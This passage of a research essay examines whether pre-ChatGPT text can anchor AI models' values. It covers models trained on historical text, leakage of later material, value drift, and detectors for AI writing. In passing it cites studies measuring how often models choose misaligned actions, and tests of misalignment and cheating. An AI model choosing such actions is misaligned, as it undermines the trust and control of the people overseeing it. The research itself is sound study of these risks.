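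About a third of the full Harvard collection has no usable date, partly because the researchers excluded periodicals, whose date fields usually cover a whole run rather than a single volume. The missing dates make it harder to trace values from one decade to the next, though not to keep out AI text. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. They first released the text under a noncommercial licence, which would have stopped an AI company from simply adding it to a product's training data.

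The software library wordfreq is a different kind of frozen record. It estimates how often people use words in more than 40 languages. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* lists its sources as social media, Wikipedia, news, books and web text. Robyn Speer, who created wordfreq, kept its data up to about 2021 and then stopped updating it. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer explained that web text now contained so much model output that it skewed the counts. One example was "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people ever had.

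Speer doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021. Even on the higher estimate, about three-quarters of web pages in 2026 contain no AI text, but anyone counting words to study how people write needs to know which pages those are. People can also pick up a model's vocabulary. Bestvater and colleagues found that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency on post-ChatGPT pages between 2023 and 2026. Word counts can't show how much of that increase came from models and how much came from people who now write a little more like them.

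## Can a model be trained on date-limited text alone?

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a chosen year. Their results come closest to testing a frozen corpus, though none set out to anchor values. Historians want to question a model whose training text doesn't include how events turned out. Finance researchers want to test forecasts on outcomes that aren't in the training text. Others want to see how well a model handles things absent from its training text, such as computer programming.

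All of them have to keep later material out of the model, just as a developer with a 2022 cutoff would have to. They have largely managed this in pretraining, but most used modern AI in post-training.

Having a modern model imitate the past would be cheaper than pretraining one on old text, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past Without Anachronism?*, tentatively concluded that reliable imitation may require such pretraining. They found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style. When they trained the model further on such prose, its output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Their team in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family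 of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and pretrained and fine-tuned each model only on text from before its cutoff.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that was the largest of this kind they knew of in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, because works that old are out of copyright in the United States.

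To measure how much the old text reduced talkie's performance, its developers trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The modern model did better on average across standard tests. Some of the questions assumed knowledge from after 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

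Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from scanning errors and the mix of subjects in old print. In a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of pre-1931 works learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it tended to insert modern facts into the old text, so the team is building its own.

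Talkie could also learn a little about things that did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few example Python programs, it wrote correct one-line programs and made small changes to the examples. It did far worse than models trained on the web, but performance improved slowly with model size.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with modern models on 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Measured by the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, talkie came first, but it did much worse than the modern models when they had to write their own answers. On tasks such as writing a passage for a particular magazine of 1903, it scored 33, against 71 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

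This suggests that a developer who wanted the views of 2021 might get more fluent answers by asking a current model to imitate them. But Underwood and colleagues found that even the best modern models caricature the past, putting too many "thees" and "thous" into Victorian dialogue and making female characters too pious. A caricature would make a poor anchor because it exaggerates differences between past and present values that an anchor should record accurately.

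### How AI got back in

Talkie needed post-training before it could hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues avoided existing examples of chatbot answers because these would have taught talkie modern facts, style and expectations. They made their own examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books with a regular structure.

This was not enough to make talkie good at following instructions. The team then had it answer a range of invented requests, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

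Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters began speaking in listicles after such feedback. A change in talkie's standard for good advice might be harder to notice. Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but an answer's helpfulness can depend on a view of what the user ought to want. The team hopes later versions of talkie can do the judging themselves.

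In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) at Waterloo, Oxford and other universities describe a stricter method. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Every answer in its post-training data comes from a passage in a historical document. A checking program rejected any answer that contained a number missing from the passage, or a missing word other than a few function words such as "the" and "this".

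Luo and colleagues then needed questions to match the answers. Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000, and people reviewed them. The team trained its own 1913 model on these pairs to write more questions, which produced 287,860 usable pairs. Modern AI therefore didn't directly write the questions in the larger set, but the 1913 model learned to write them from Claude Opus's examples. The team also used language models to pick the best 1,000 answers and later to discard incoherent pairs.

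The vocabulary rule keeps out modern words but not necessarily modern views. A speech from 1890 against votes for women contains nearly every word needed to argue for them. A modern judge could also shift the balance of opinion by preferring answers that seem sensible today. Luo and colleagues did not test for either effect.

TypewriterLM is also a weak model by modern standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag). Guessing would score about 25%.

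| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Style accounts for some of the shortfall. When Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite HellaSwag questions about timeless activities in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48% to 41%.

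In a test of instruction-following, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, another historical model, whose makers used answers freely written by modern AI. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that a historical model doesn't need such answers. But GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters, so despite the near-tie, avoiding those answers may have made TypewriterLM worse at following instructions.

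The ChronoGPT models were developed for finance and have much later cutoffs, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced them to remove hindsight from forecasts, and found that hindsight made only a modest difference when predicting stock returns from news. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned them into chatbots by training them on about 425,000 examples of requests and answers, after GPT-4.1 had removed any that seemed to need knowledge from after 1999.

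That filter screened for facts, companies and technologies, but not for attitudes. GPT-3 had generated about 67,000 of the examples, and most of the rest came from a collection published in 2024. The 1999 model therefore has no information about the iPhone, but it learned to behave as an assistant from chatbot-era material. This matters little for forecasting stocks, but it would defeat the purpose of a value anchor.

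### Temporal leakage

Talkie shows clear signs of temporal leakage. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents containing phrases too modern for 1930, but the filter missed some. They say the missed material likely came from recent documents with the wrong date and from old documents to which an editor later added an introduction or footnotes.

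Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, to periodicals. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a journal founded before 1913 can add decades of later volumes to the training data. This is how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the model.

Books that carry no date can also be misdated. For *Lüshi-1840*, a Chinese model whose training text was meant to end at 1840, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century writing and hardly any text from the two centuries before 1840. Liu rebuilt it, and most of the names that the new rules targeted as signs of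 later writing no longer appeared. A second search, using clues that the rules did not rely on, still found at least four books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Translations cause a similar problem. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a Polish corpus ending in 1918 and found that it included eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Up to 0.38% of the corpus may be later text from the same online library. With a 2022 cutoff, the equivalent would be a nineteenth-century novel that someone translated with a chatbot in 2024.

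Researchers check a finished model for leakage by asking it about events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues used 1,744 questions about events since 1700. By a lenient standard, Talkie correctly described 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The figures for TypewriterLM were 20% and 0.6%. These leakage rates are low, but a weak model can pass such a test because it answers few questions correctly about any period. In a test by He and colleagues, no ChronoGPT chatbot could name a president elected after its cutoff. But the 2016 version got only two of the four earlier presidents right, so its failure to name later ones is weak evidence that it had no leakage.

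Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. Suppose a copy of an 1850 memoir has a 1960 introduction that calls the author's view of slavery shameful. If the introduction mentions no recent person or event, a filter for anachronistic phrases will miss it, and no quiz about dates will reveal what the model learned from it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have reached their model undetected.

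### Which training stage sets a model's values?

The experiments suggest that both pretraining and post-training shape a model's values, and that the example answers at the start of post-training have an especially strong influence. If so, freezing the pretraining corpus matters, but Claude's part in talkie's post-training is still a concern.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models 550 questions during post-training, on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to copy example answers. One model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of that stage.

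The direction of the change depended on the training examples. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, like GPT-3.5 itself. Models trained on Alpaca, a set of AI-generated examples, became more supportive of whatever the question was about. People built both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. Yet the way an earlier model answered shaped the next model's stance on immigration, which is a small example of the feedback loop.

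Training on standard preference data usually changed the model's values much less, because the better and worse answers tended to differ in style rather than opinion. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points. When they built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, preference training could move values further, and one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 53 points. Verified human raters may therefore do little to anchor a model's values if the answers they compare express the same values.

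*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. It compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions and the finished models behaved very similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating. The paper limits its claim to Gemini, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

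*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of pretraining than Bhatia and colleagues' study, which did not vary it. A reward model, usually built from an existing language model, learns from preference data to score answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. One developer trained two reward models on identical preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "love" and the Llama version to variations of "freedom".

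Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the original pretrained models. In their own experiments, it shrank as they added human preferences, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Gemma and Llama close together, and a gap with a third family, Qwen, still remained. These tests use single words, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot would advise someone, but they show that pretraining has already shaped a model before raters' preferences are added.

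*Alignment Pretraining* found that most of the benefit from favourable stories about AI came from including them in the last 10% of pretraining. The model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, after both had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers might therefore get much of an anchor's effect by putting it near the end of pretraining, without filling the whole corpus with it. However, the study did not test human moral writing, and AI systems wrote all the added stories.

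Later training can also undo earlier training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to American opinion polls, varying the share that matched the majority view of Democrats or Republicans. The models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix brought even the most partisan models back to balance, at least on questions that the training covered. Preference training on an even mix left them about as partisan as before.

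Liu and colleagues then used the opinionated models as teachers for smaller ones. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings even when the teaching material contained no opinion questions. AI-written examples are therefore risky for an anchored model, even if they are only about summarising documents. Screening the examples may not solve the problem, since *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

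### Moving the cutoff to 2022

A developer with a 2022 cutoff would avoid some of talkie's worst problems. Most of the text was digital from the start, so it would contain few scanning errors. It would also cover modern science and software, and there would be far more of it. The capability gap between talkie and its twin is therefore a poor guide to how much capability a model would lose with a 2022 cutoff.

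Post-training would still be a problem, because most ready-made examples of assistant answers are newer than ChatGPT or come from models. TypewriterLM offers a partial solution. One version was trained on only 1,030 examples and did slightly better against GPT-1900 than the version trained on all 287,860 pairs, though it was significantly worse than talkie at following precise instructions. A developer could probably find or adapt a few thousand good answers that people wrote before 2022, for example in advice columns or on question-and-answer sites. The resulting assistant would be less polished, and whoever selected the answers would strongly influence its values.

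Old text also contains old ideas about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines, cut the rate of misaligned choices before post-training from 45% to 31%. A corpus from 2022 would include decades of that fiction but almost no accounts of how people use chatbots. It might therefore contain values free of AI influence but a gloomy, outdated picture of AI.

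The main drawback is missing knowledge. A model whose training text ends in 2022 contains no information about later wars, laws, medicines or software, and the gap grows every year. Values can become outdated too, as the moral judgments of a model trained on text up to 1930 show, but most users of a 2022 model would have problems with outdated facts first.

The developer could continue pretraining on newer text, but that text carries values as well as facts. If a country legalised assisted dying in 2025, the model should know. The articles that report the change also argue about it, and a chatbot may have helped write them. Kocur also cites earlier research in which continued pretraining recovered only part of what models lose as they age. Having a newer model rewrite the news as plain facts would remove the explicit arguments, but Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of that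 model's leanings could still get through.

Another approach is to update the model first and then anchor it with supervised fine-tuning on human answers from before 2022. Experiments by Liu and colleagues make this plausible, since a final round of fine-tuning could reset a model's opinions. But the reset was for poll questions that the training data covered, and their training had a weaker effect on other questions. A few thousand old answers could not cover every moral question users will ask.

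The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and supply current documents with each question. Talkie's one-line programs show that a model can use information its training never included, and a 2022 model would start with a much better grasp of the modern world than Talkie. What it reads could still shift its values, though perhaps less if every stage of training had reinforced the same values. When Liu and colleagues tried to override their models' opinions during use, they flipped 58% of the answers in one group that had stayed neutral throughout training, but only 2% in a group that had leaned Republican throughout.

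## How fast do values in frozen text go out of date?

A corpus frozen in October 2022 is now four years old. How out of date its values are depends on how quickly people change their minds, and surveys have measured this for decades.

### How much people changed

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) tests whether language models can represent cultural change, but its survey data also show how quickly an anchor might go out of date. The dataset contains 10,360 pairs of survey results, and each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in two different years. The results come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, two long-running projects that repeat their questions over time, and cover 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

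Saha and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (the answers had not changed) to 1 (everyone had moved from one end of the answer scale to the other). On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.1 means that support rose or fell by 10 percentage points.

| Shift | Score | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate | Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong | 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
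| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

About 21% of the pairs (2,218) had a strong or very strong shift. Most of these changes took much longer than the four years since ChatGPT's release. Each pair compares the newest survey with the oldest available one. The gap between the two surveys is often a decade or more and can exceed 30 years, though a few pairs are only about five years apart.

In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule a good way to govern rose from 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, a score of about 0.25 over 22 years. Opinion in France moved faster. The share of people who agreed that the public worried too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 47% in 2010 to 17% in 2020.

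At a steady pace, those changes would come to about 6 points in Bangladesh and 12 in France over four years. Both shifts are unusually large, so an anchor from 2022 is probably still close to current opinion on most questions, but it could be off by ten points or more on a few. Frozen web text will be less current than a survey of the same date, because much of it is older than the crawl.

These surveys contain almost no data on how values have changed since ChatGPT's release. The *ChronoCulture* data end in 2022, and the next round of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote. The estimate for the past four years assumes that people have kept changing at about their earlier pace.

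Comparing only two dates can also hide a reversal. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) followed 40 countries through three or four rounds of the World Values Survey, from about 1999 to 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, equality and self-expression.

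Values barely moved in four countries and moved in a fairly consistent direction in ten. In six others (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), they turned back sharply. The survey data were too uncertain to classify the other 20. Where values turn back, an anchor can become outdated and later more accurate again without anyone changing it.

### How far current models lag

Daryani and colleagues also asked four recent models to estimate how people in each country would answer ten questions from the survey, without naming a year. They then checked which survey round each estimate matched best. The table covers the 36 countries whose values had changed measurably.

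| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | About 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | About 57% |

The latest surveys are themselves several years old, so the models could be further behind the present than these figures suggest.

But part of the lag may be ordinary inaccuracy rather than outdated opinion. With only three or four surveys per country, picking one at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys. The models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97 surveys, better than chance but not by much. Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison for an older model, Llama 3.3. For questions with three or more survey years, the newest year matched the model's answers best 36% of the time, against 31% expected by chance.

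When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances across countries, all four models were closest to the most recent survey. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had found a similar pattern in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which compared answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions common to all three. Both models matched the newest round best, though this test covered only countries that the models already represented fairly well.

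Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that the match arises because the people who rate model answers hold present-day views and because recent opinions are easier to find online than older ones. A model frozen in 2022 would have neither newer raters nor newer text, so it would probably fall further behind every year. The results for current models are therefore only indirect evidence about a frozen one.

Estimating public opinion is also different from giving advice. A frozen model could read a news article and correctly report that most people now support assisted dying, yet still advise a user according to the attitudes of 2022. Daryani and colleagues tested only the ability to estimate public opinion.

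Current models also tend to underestimate how much countries change. In the ten countries that moved in a consistent direction, the typical model estimate was between 45% and 68% of the actual change. The models reproduced the six reversals in only four of 24 attempts, even though Daryani and colleagues gave them the year of each survey. A developer therefore could not safely adjust an anchor using a current model's estimate of how far public values have moved since the anchor's date.

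### An extreme case from 1930

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, gives an idea of how outdated values become after nearly a century. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences about moral questions with a verdict and a reason. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, same-sex relations, women in high political office, and a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household.

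The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It also called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested topics, and drew four of the twelve from a list of survey questions on which American opinion had moved a lot, so their result does not show that five-sixths of moral opinion has reversed since 1930. They also had to make GPT-5.5 take a side, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it had commented on the question instead.

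Talkie is not a reliable record of opinion in 1930 either. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, the earliest from 1936, and talkie agreed with the poll result on only five. Yakura and colleagues warn that the model extends text that people of the time wrote and later generations preserved, and that this text favours the educated and well connected. A model frozen in 2022 would draw on a broader range of writers, but its answers would still not measure public opinion as a poll does.

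The researchers then had 240 people in the United States and Britain each talk to one of the two models. Before the conversation, both groups tended to think that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. Those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of the past from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The GPT-5.5 group's rating hardly changed.

Yakura and colleagues found little sign that talkie made people reconsider their own values. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last. Still, an outdated model might be useful for comparison with the present, even if nobody should take its advice.

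### Does old data lock in old values?

The worry that static training data could hold back social change is older than ChatGPT. In the 2021 DeepMind report *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues describe this risk as value lock-in, drawing on work by Emily Bender and colleagues from the same year.

Language carries social norms, so a model trained on the text of one period reproduces the norms of that period. People then change how they speak and what they accept. English speakers, for instance, used to refer to any doctor as "he" by default, and gay people reclaimed "queer", which had been an insult. A model that stays the same keeps producing the old usage. If enough people rely on the model, the old norms become harder to replace, and movements that use language to challenge them may be less likely to succeed.

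Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers must keep updating a model with newer and broader data, unless they mean it to represent a particular community and time. They cite earlier research in which models were worse at predicting text written after their training period. Making the models larger did not solve this, but training them on newer text helped. Because that research is about predicting language, it is better evidence that old models fall behind than that they hold society back.

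The same report describes the feedback loop that anchors are meant to interrupt. In 2021 developers could update a model without adding much to this loop, because people still wrote nearly all new text without a chatbot's help. Today the new text needed to bring a model up to date includes text that models wrote or influenced.

How much an anchor would lock in values depends on how developers use it. Weidinger and colleagues had in mind a model trained entirely on old data and never updated. An anchor that supplies only part of the training data would slow social change rather than stop it, although in the toy model even a one-fifth share eventually stopped it.

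#### When slow change helps

Someone defending a fixed anchor could reply that slowing change is sometimes good. A model anchored in Bangladeshi opinion from 1996 would have kept treating army rule as a bad idea while public support for it grew. People who value elected government would welcome that. Many countries similarly make their constitutions hard to amend so that a temporary majority cannot easily remove basic protections. The six countries that turned back also show that a recent shift in values may not last.

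An anchor slows good and bad changes alike. Anchoring a model in American opinion from the 1950s would have preserved its support for racial segregation in many places long after the public had turned against it. Constitutions at least have an amendment procedure that lets people argue about a change and then adopt it. A developer who anchors a model would need a similar procedure, and would have to decide who gets a vote.

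#### When the change comes from AI

Another argument for keeping old data is that AI may have caused some of the change in values since 2022, which an updated anchor would include. But opinion in Bangladesh and France moved a long way before chatbots existed, so a gap between a 2022 anchor and current opinion is weak evidence of AI's influence. Comparing the gap with the trend before 2022 would not be enough either, because trends in values also reverse without AI. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether heavy chatbot users have changed more than similar people who use chatbots less. Even that comparison would miss AI's indirect influence on people who never use a chatbot.

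#### Aligning AI with neither past nor present opinion

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject binding AI to current values at all, because what people prefer often conflicts with the kind of society they say they want. In several countries, for example, most people regard personal connections as a normal way to get a job, although few would call that fair. The same objection applies to the values of 2021.

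One proposal is a minimum standard that does not depend on opinion. It would require a model to solve the user's actual problem as well as it can while being factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Developers would test the model against real outcomes, such as whether its forecasts come true and its business plans work. Above that minimum, the model could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements about values.

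A standard that requires a model to be accurate and honest should go out of date more slowly than a record of opinions, because it can stay the same when facts and laws change. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice of standard comes from a particular tradition, but they think the standard's reliance on outside tests makes it different from ordinary social values.

The proposal is less helpful on the questions where talkie and GPT-5.5 disagreed. A model could be accurate, honest and respectful of the law while either supporting or opposing the death penalty. On hitting children, it would have to report the evidence of harm, but that evidence alone does not settle what parents should be allowed to do. For such questions, a developer still needs some record of what people value, and any such record comes from a particular time.

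### Ways to keep an anchor current

One option is a rolling cutoff, which admits text only after it reaches a certain age. With a five-year delay, the newest text in the anchor would always be about five years old. But text from ChatGPT's first weeks will reach that age in late 2027, and the anchor would then start to admit AI-influenced writing. A ten-year delay would postpone this to late 2032 but make the anchor's values older. Either delay would give researchers time to learn how AI had affected people's views, but neither would keep the influence out permanently.

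A developer could instead update some questions and leave others fixed. A quarter of the pairs in *ChronoCulture* stayed stable, often over long periods, so old data may serve well for some values. Attitudes to family life look like poor candidates for leaving fixed, since questions about family moved furthest on average among the strong and very strong shifts in the International Social Survey Programme. The developer would also have to sort questions separately for each country, because views that are stable in one can be changing quickly in another.

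Date tags would let a developer train one model on both old and new text. The developer would label each training document with the date its text was written, then ask the model to answer according to the values of a chosen year. This could preserve knowledge of recent events while keeping older values available for comparison.

Saha and colleagues found that naming a year in their questions improved current models' predictions in 20% to 44% of cases but worsened them about as often. Naming the older year did help on average where opinion had shifted very strongly. But across the cases with at least a moderate shift, changing the year changed a model's predictions only slightly, and the predictions for both years were usually closer to one year's survey results than to the other's.

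A model trained with date tags might do better, because current models learn mostly from text without reliable dates. Much of the web lacks them, so the developer would have to estimate them. Tags might let a model distinguish the values of 2021 from those of 2026, but someone still has to make the main decision about which values it should follow when a user asks for advice.

*ProgressGym* pursues the most ambitious option, which is to learn the direction of moral change and continue it. A successful method could start from an anchor and estimate how people's values would have developed since.

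The simplest way to predict values is to extend the latest trend. If support for a practice fell from 60% to 50% between two surveys, the prediction for the next would be 40%. This works while change continues in one direction. But Daryani and colleagues found that six of the 16 countries they could classify as either moving consistently or turning back had turned back. At each of those turns, extending the trend would have moved the anchor away from public opinion. Such reversals may matter less to *ProgressGym*, which works in steps of a century, but a developer updating an anchor every few years would encounter them.

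Language models cannot yet reliably predict such turns. Saha and colleagues tested six models on *ChronoCulture*. For the larger shifts, the models got the direction right in 94% of cases about family, but in only about half of those about democracy and social inequality. They also predicted noticeable change in roughly a third of the pairs where opinion had stayed stable. Most of the questions were about the past, so the models could have learned from text written after the change. Forecasting is harder because that text does not exist yet.

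A developer could base the forecast only on surveys and writing from before ChatGPT, which would keep AI's influence out of the estimated trend. The first few years of such a forecast might be reasonable for values that had been moving steadily. After that it would depend more and more on guesswork, and it could provide little information about issues that did not exist before 2022.

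## Can detectors filter AI writing out of newer text?

A frozen corpus contains nothing about events since its cutoff, so a developer might prefer to collect newer text and remove the AI writing from it. For English prose of a few hundred words, the best detectors now flag almost no human writing and catch nearly everything that a chatbot writes from a plain request. They miss more when a model imitates a particular writer. Most also check only wording, so they miss opinions that people take from a chatbot and put in their own words.

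### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. At each point in the text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Models tend to produce likely words, so a text made up almost entirely of likely words may well have come from a model.

Some passages are predictable whoever writes them, though. After "the United States of", nearly everyone would write "America". Methods such as Fast-DetectGPT allow for this by comparing how surprising each word is with how surprising the scoring model expected it to be. Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, use a simple version:

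score = average of (*L* − *E*) over all the words

Here *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that actually appears, so unlikely words have a high *L*. *E* is the average *L* of all the words that could have appeared, weighted by their probability. The two tend to be close in human writing, but *L* tends to be lower than *E* in AI writing, which makes the score negative.

This method needs no training examples, but it works best when the scoring model also wrote the text, and someone filtering the web doesn't know which model wrote a page. When Han and colleagues used the same small model for writing and scoring, Fast-DetectGPT ranked a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text about 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-2 XL scored text from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the figures were 82% and 90%.

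The other main kind of detector is a classifier that learns from examples. Its developers collect human texts, have models write counterparts to them, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Pangram's detectors work this way. The weakness of these classifiers is that AI writing changes with every new model. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) cites earlier studies in which classifiers did little better than chance on text from model families missing from their training data. A developer who filters new text every year would therefore have to keep retraining the filter.

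General-purpose chatbots can now do the job as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave several of them the same short instructions and 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, and Pangram flagged none. (One member of the team works for Pangram.)

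Chatbots may be too expensive to use as detectors across the whole web. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, far less than Pangram's list price of $376. But the last Common Crawl snapshot before ChatGPT holds 3.15 billion pages, and checking a snapshot of that size at GPT-6.1 Sol's rate would cost about $85 million if the pages were as long as the test documents.

### Scoring mixed authorship

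Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by AI. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were for changes to the user's own text. The paper's detector, also called EditLens, scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI).

Thai and colleagues created training data for EditLens by having three models edit human-written reviews, stories, news articles and web pages from before chatbots. The editing instructions ranged from fixing mistakes to adding description. The team measured how far each edited version had moved from its original, either in overall meaning or in the share of phrases without a close match. They then trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

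A score of 0.2 therefore estimates how heavily a model reworked the text, not the probability that AI wrote it or the share that AI wrote. Bestvater and colleagues chose 0.2 as the threshold for Pew's web study because it aligned an open version of EditLens with the labels from Pangram's commercial detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 from a similar version as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. Pew's threshold is near the bottom of the edited range, so its count can include pages that a person wrote and a model revised.

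The open and commercial detectors agreed on 96% of the pages that Pew ran through both. But most of those pages were written by humans, so the detectors would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 out of a possible 1.

In tests by its developers, Thai and colleagues, EditLens correctly sorted 90% of texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 75% for GPTZero, a rival detector. They also tried EditLens on text that people had revised with Grammarly, a writing assistant. Asking Grammarly to fix mistakes produced the lowest scores, and asking it to add detail produced some of the highest.

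Someone collecting value data has to decide how much AI editing to accept. A low limit would discard posts whose authors only wanted their grammar corrected, while a high limit would admit posts whose arguments a model had rewritten.

Removing only the AI passages from a mixed page is less reliable. In a small case study, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 classified identical sentences differently when the surrounding text changed. The detector also rated a 2024 article as 93% human, even though the article openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT.

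### What is left after filtering

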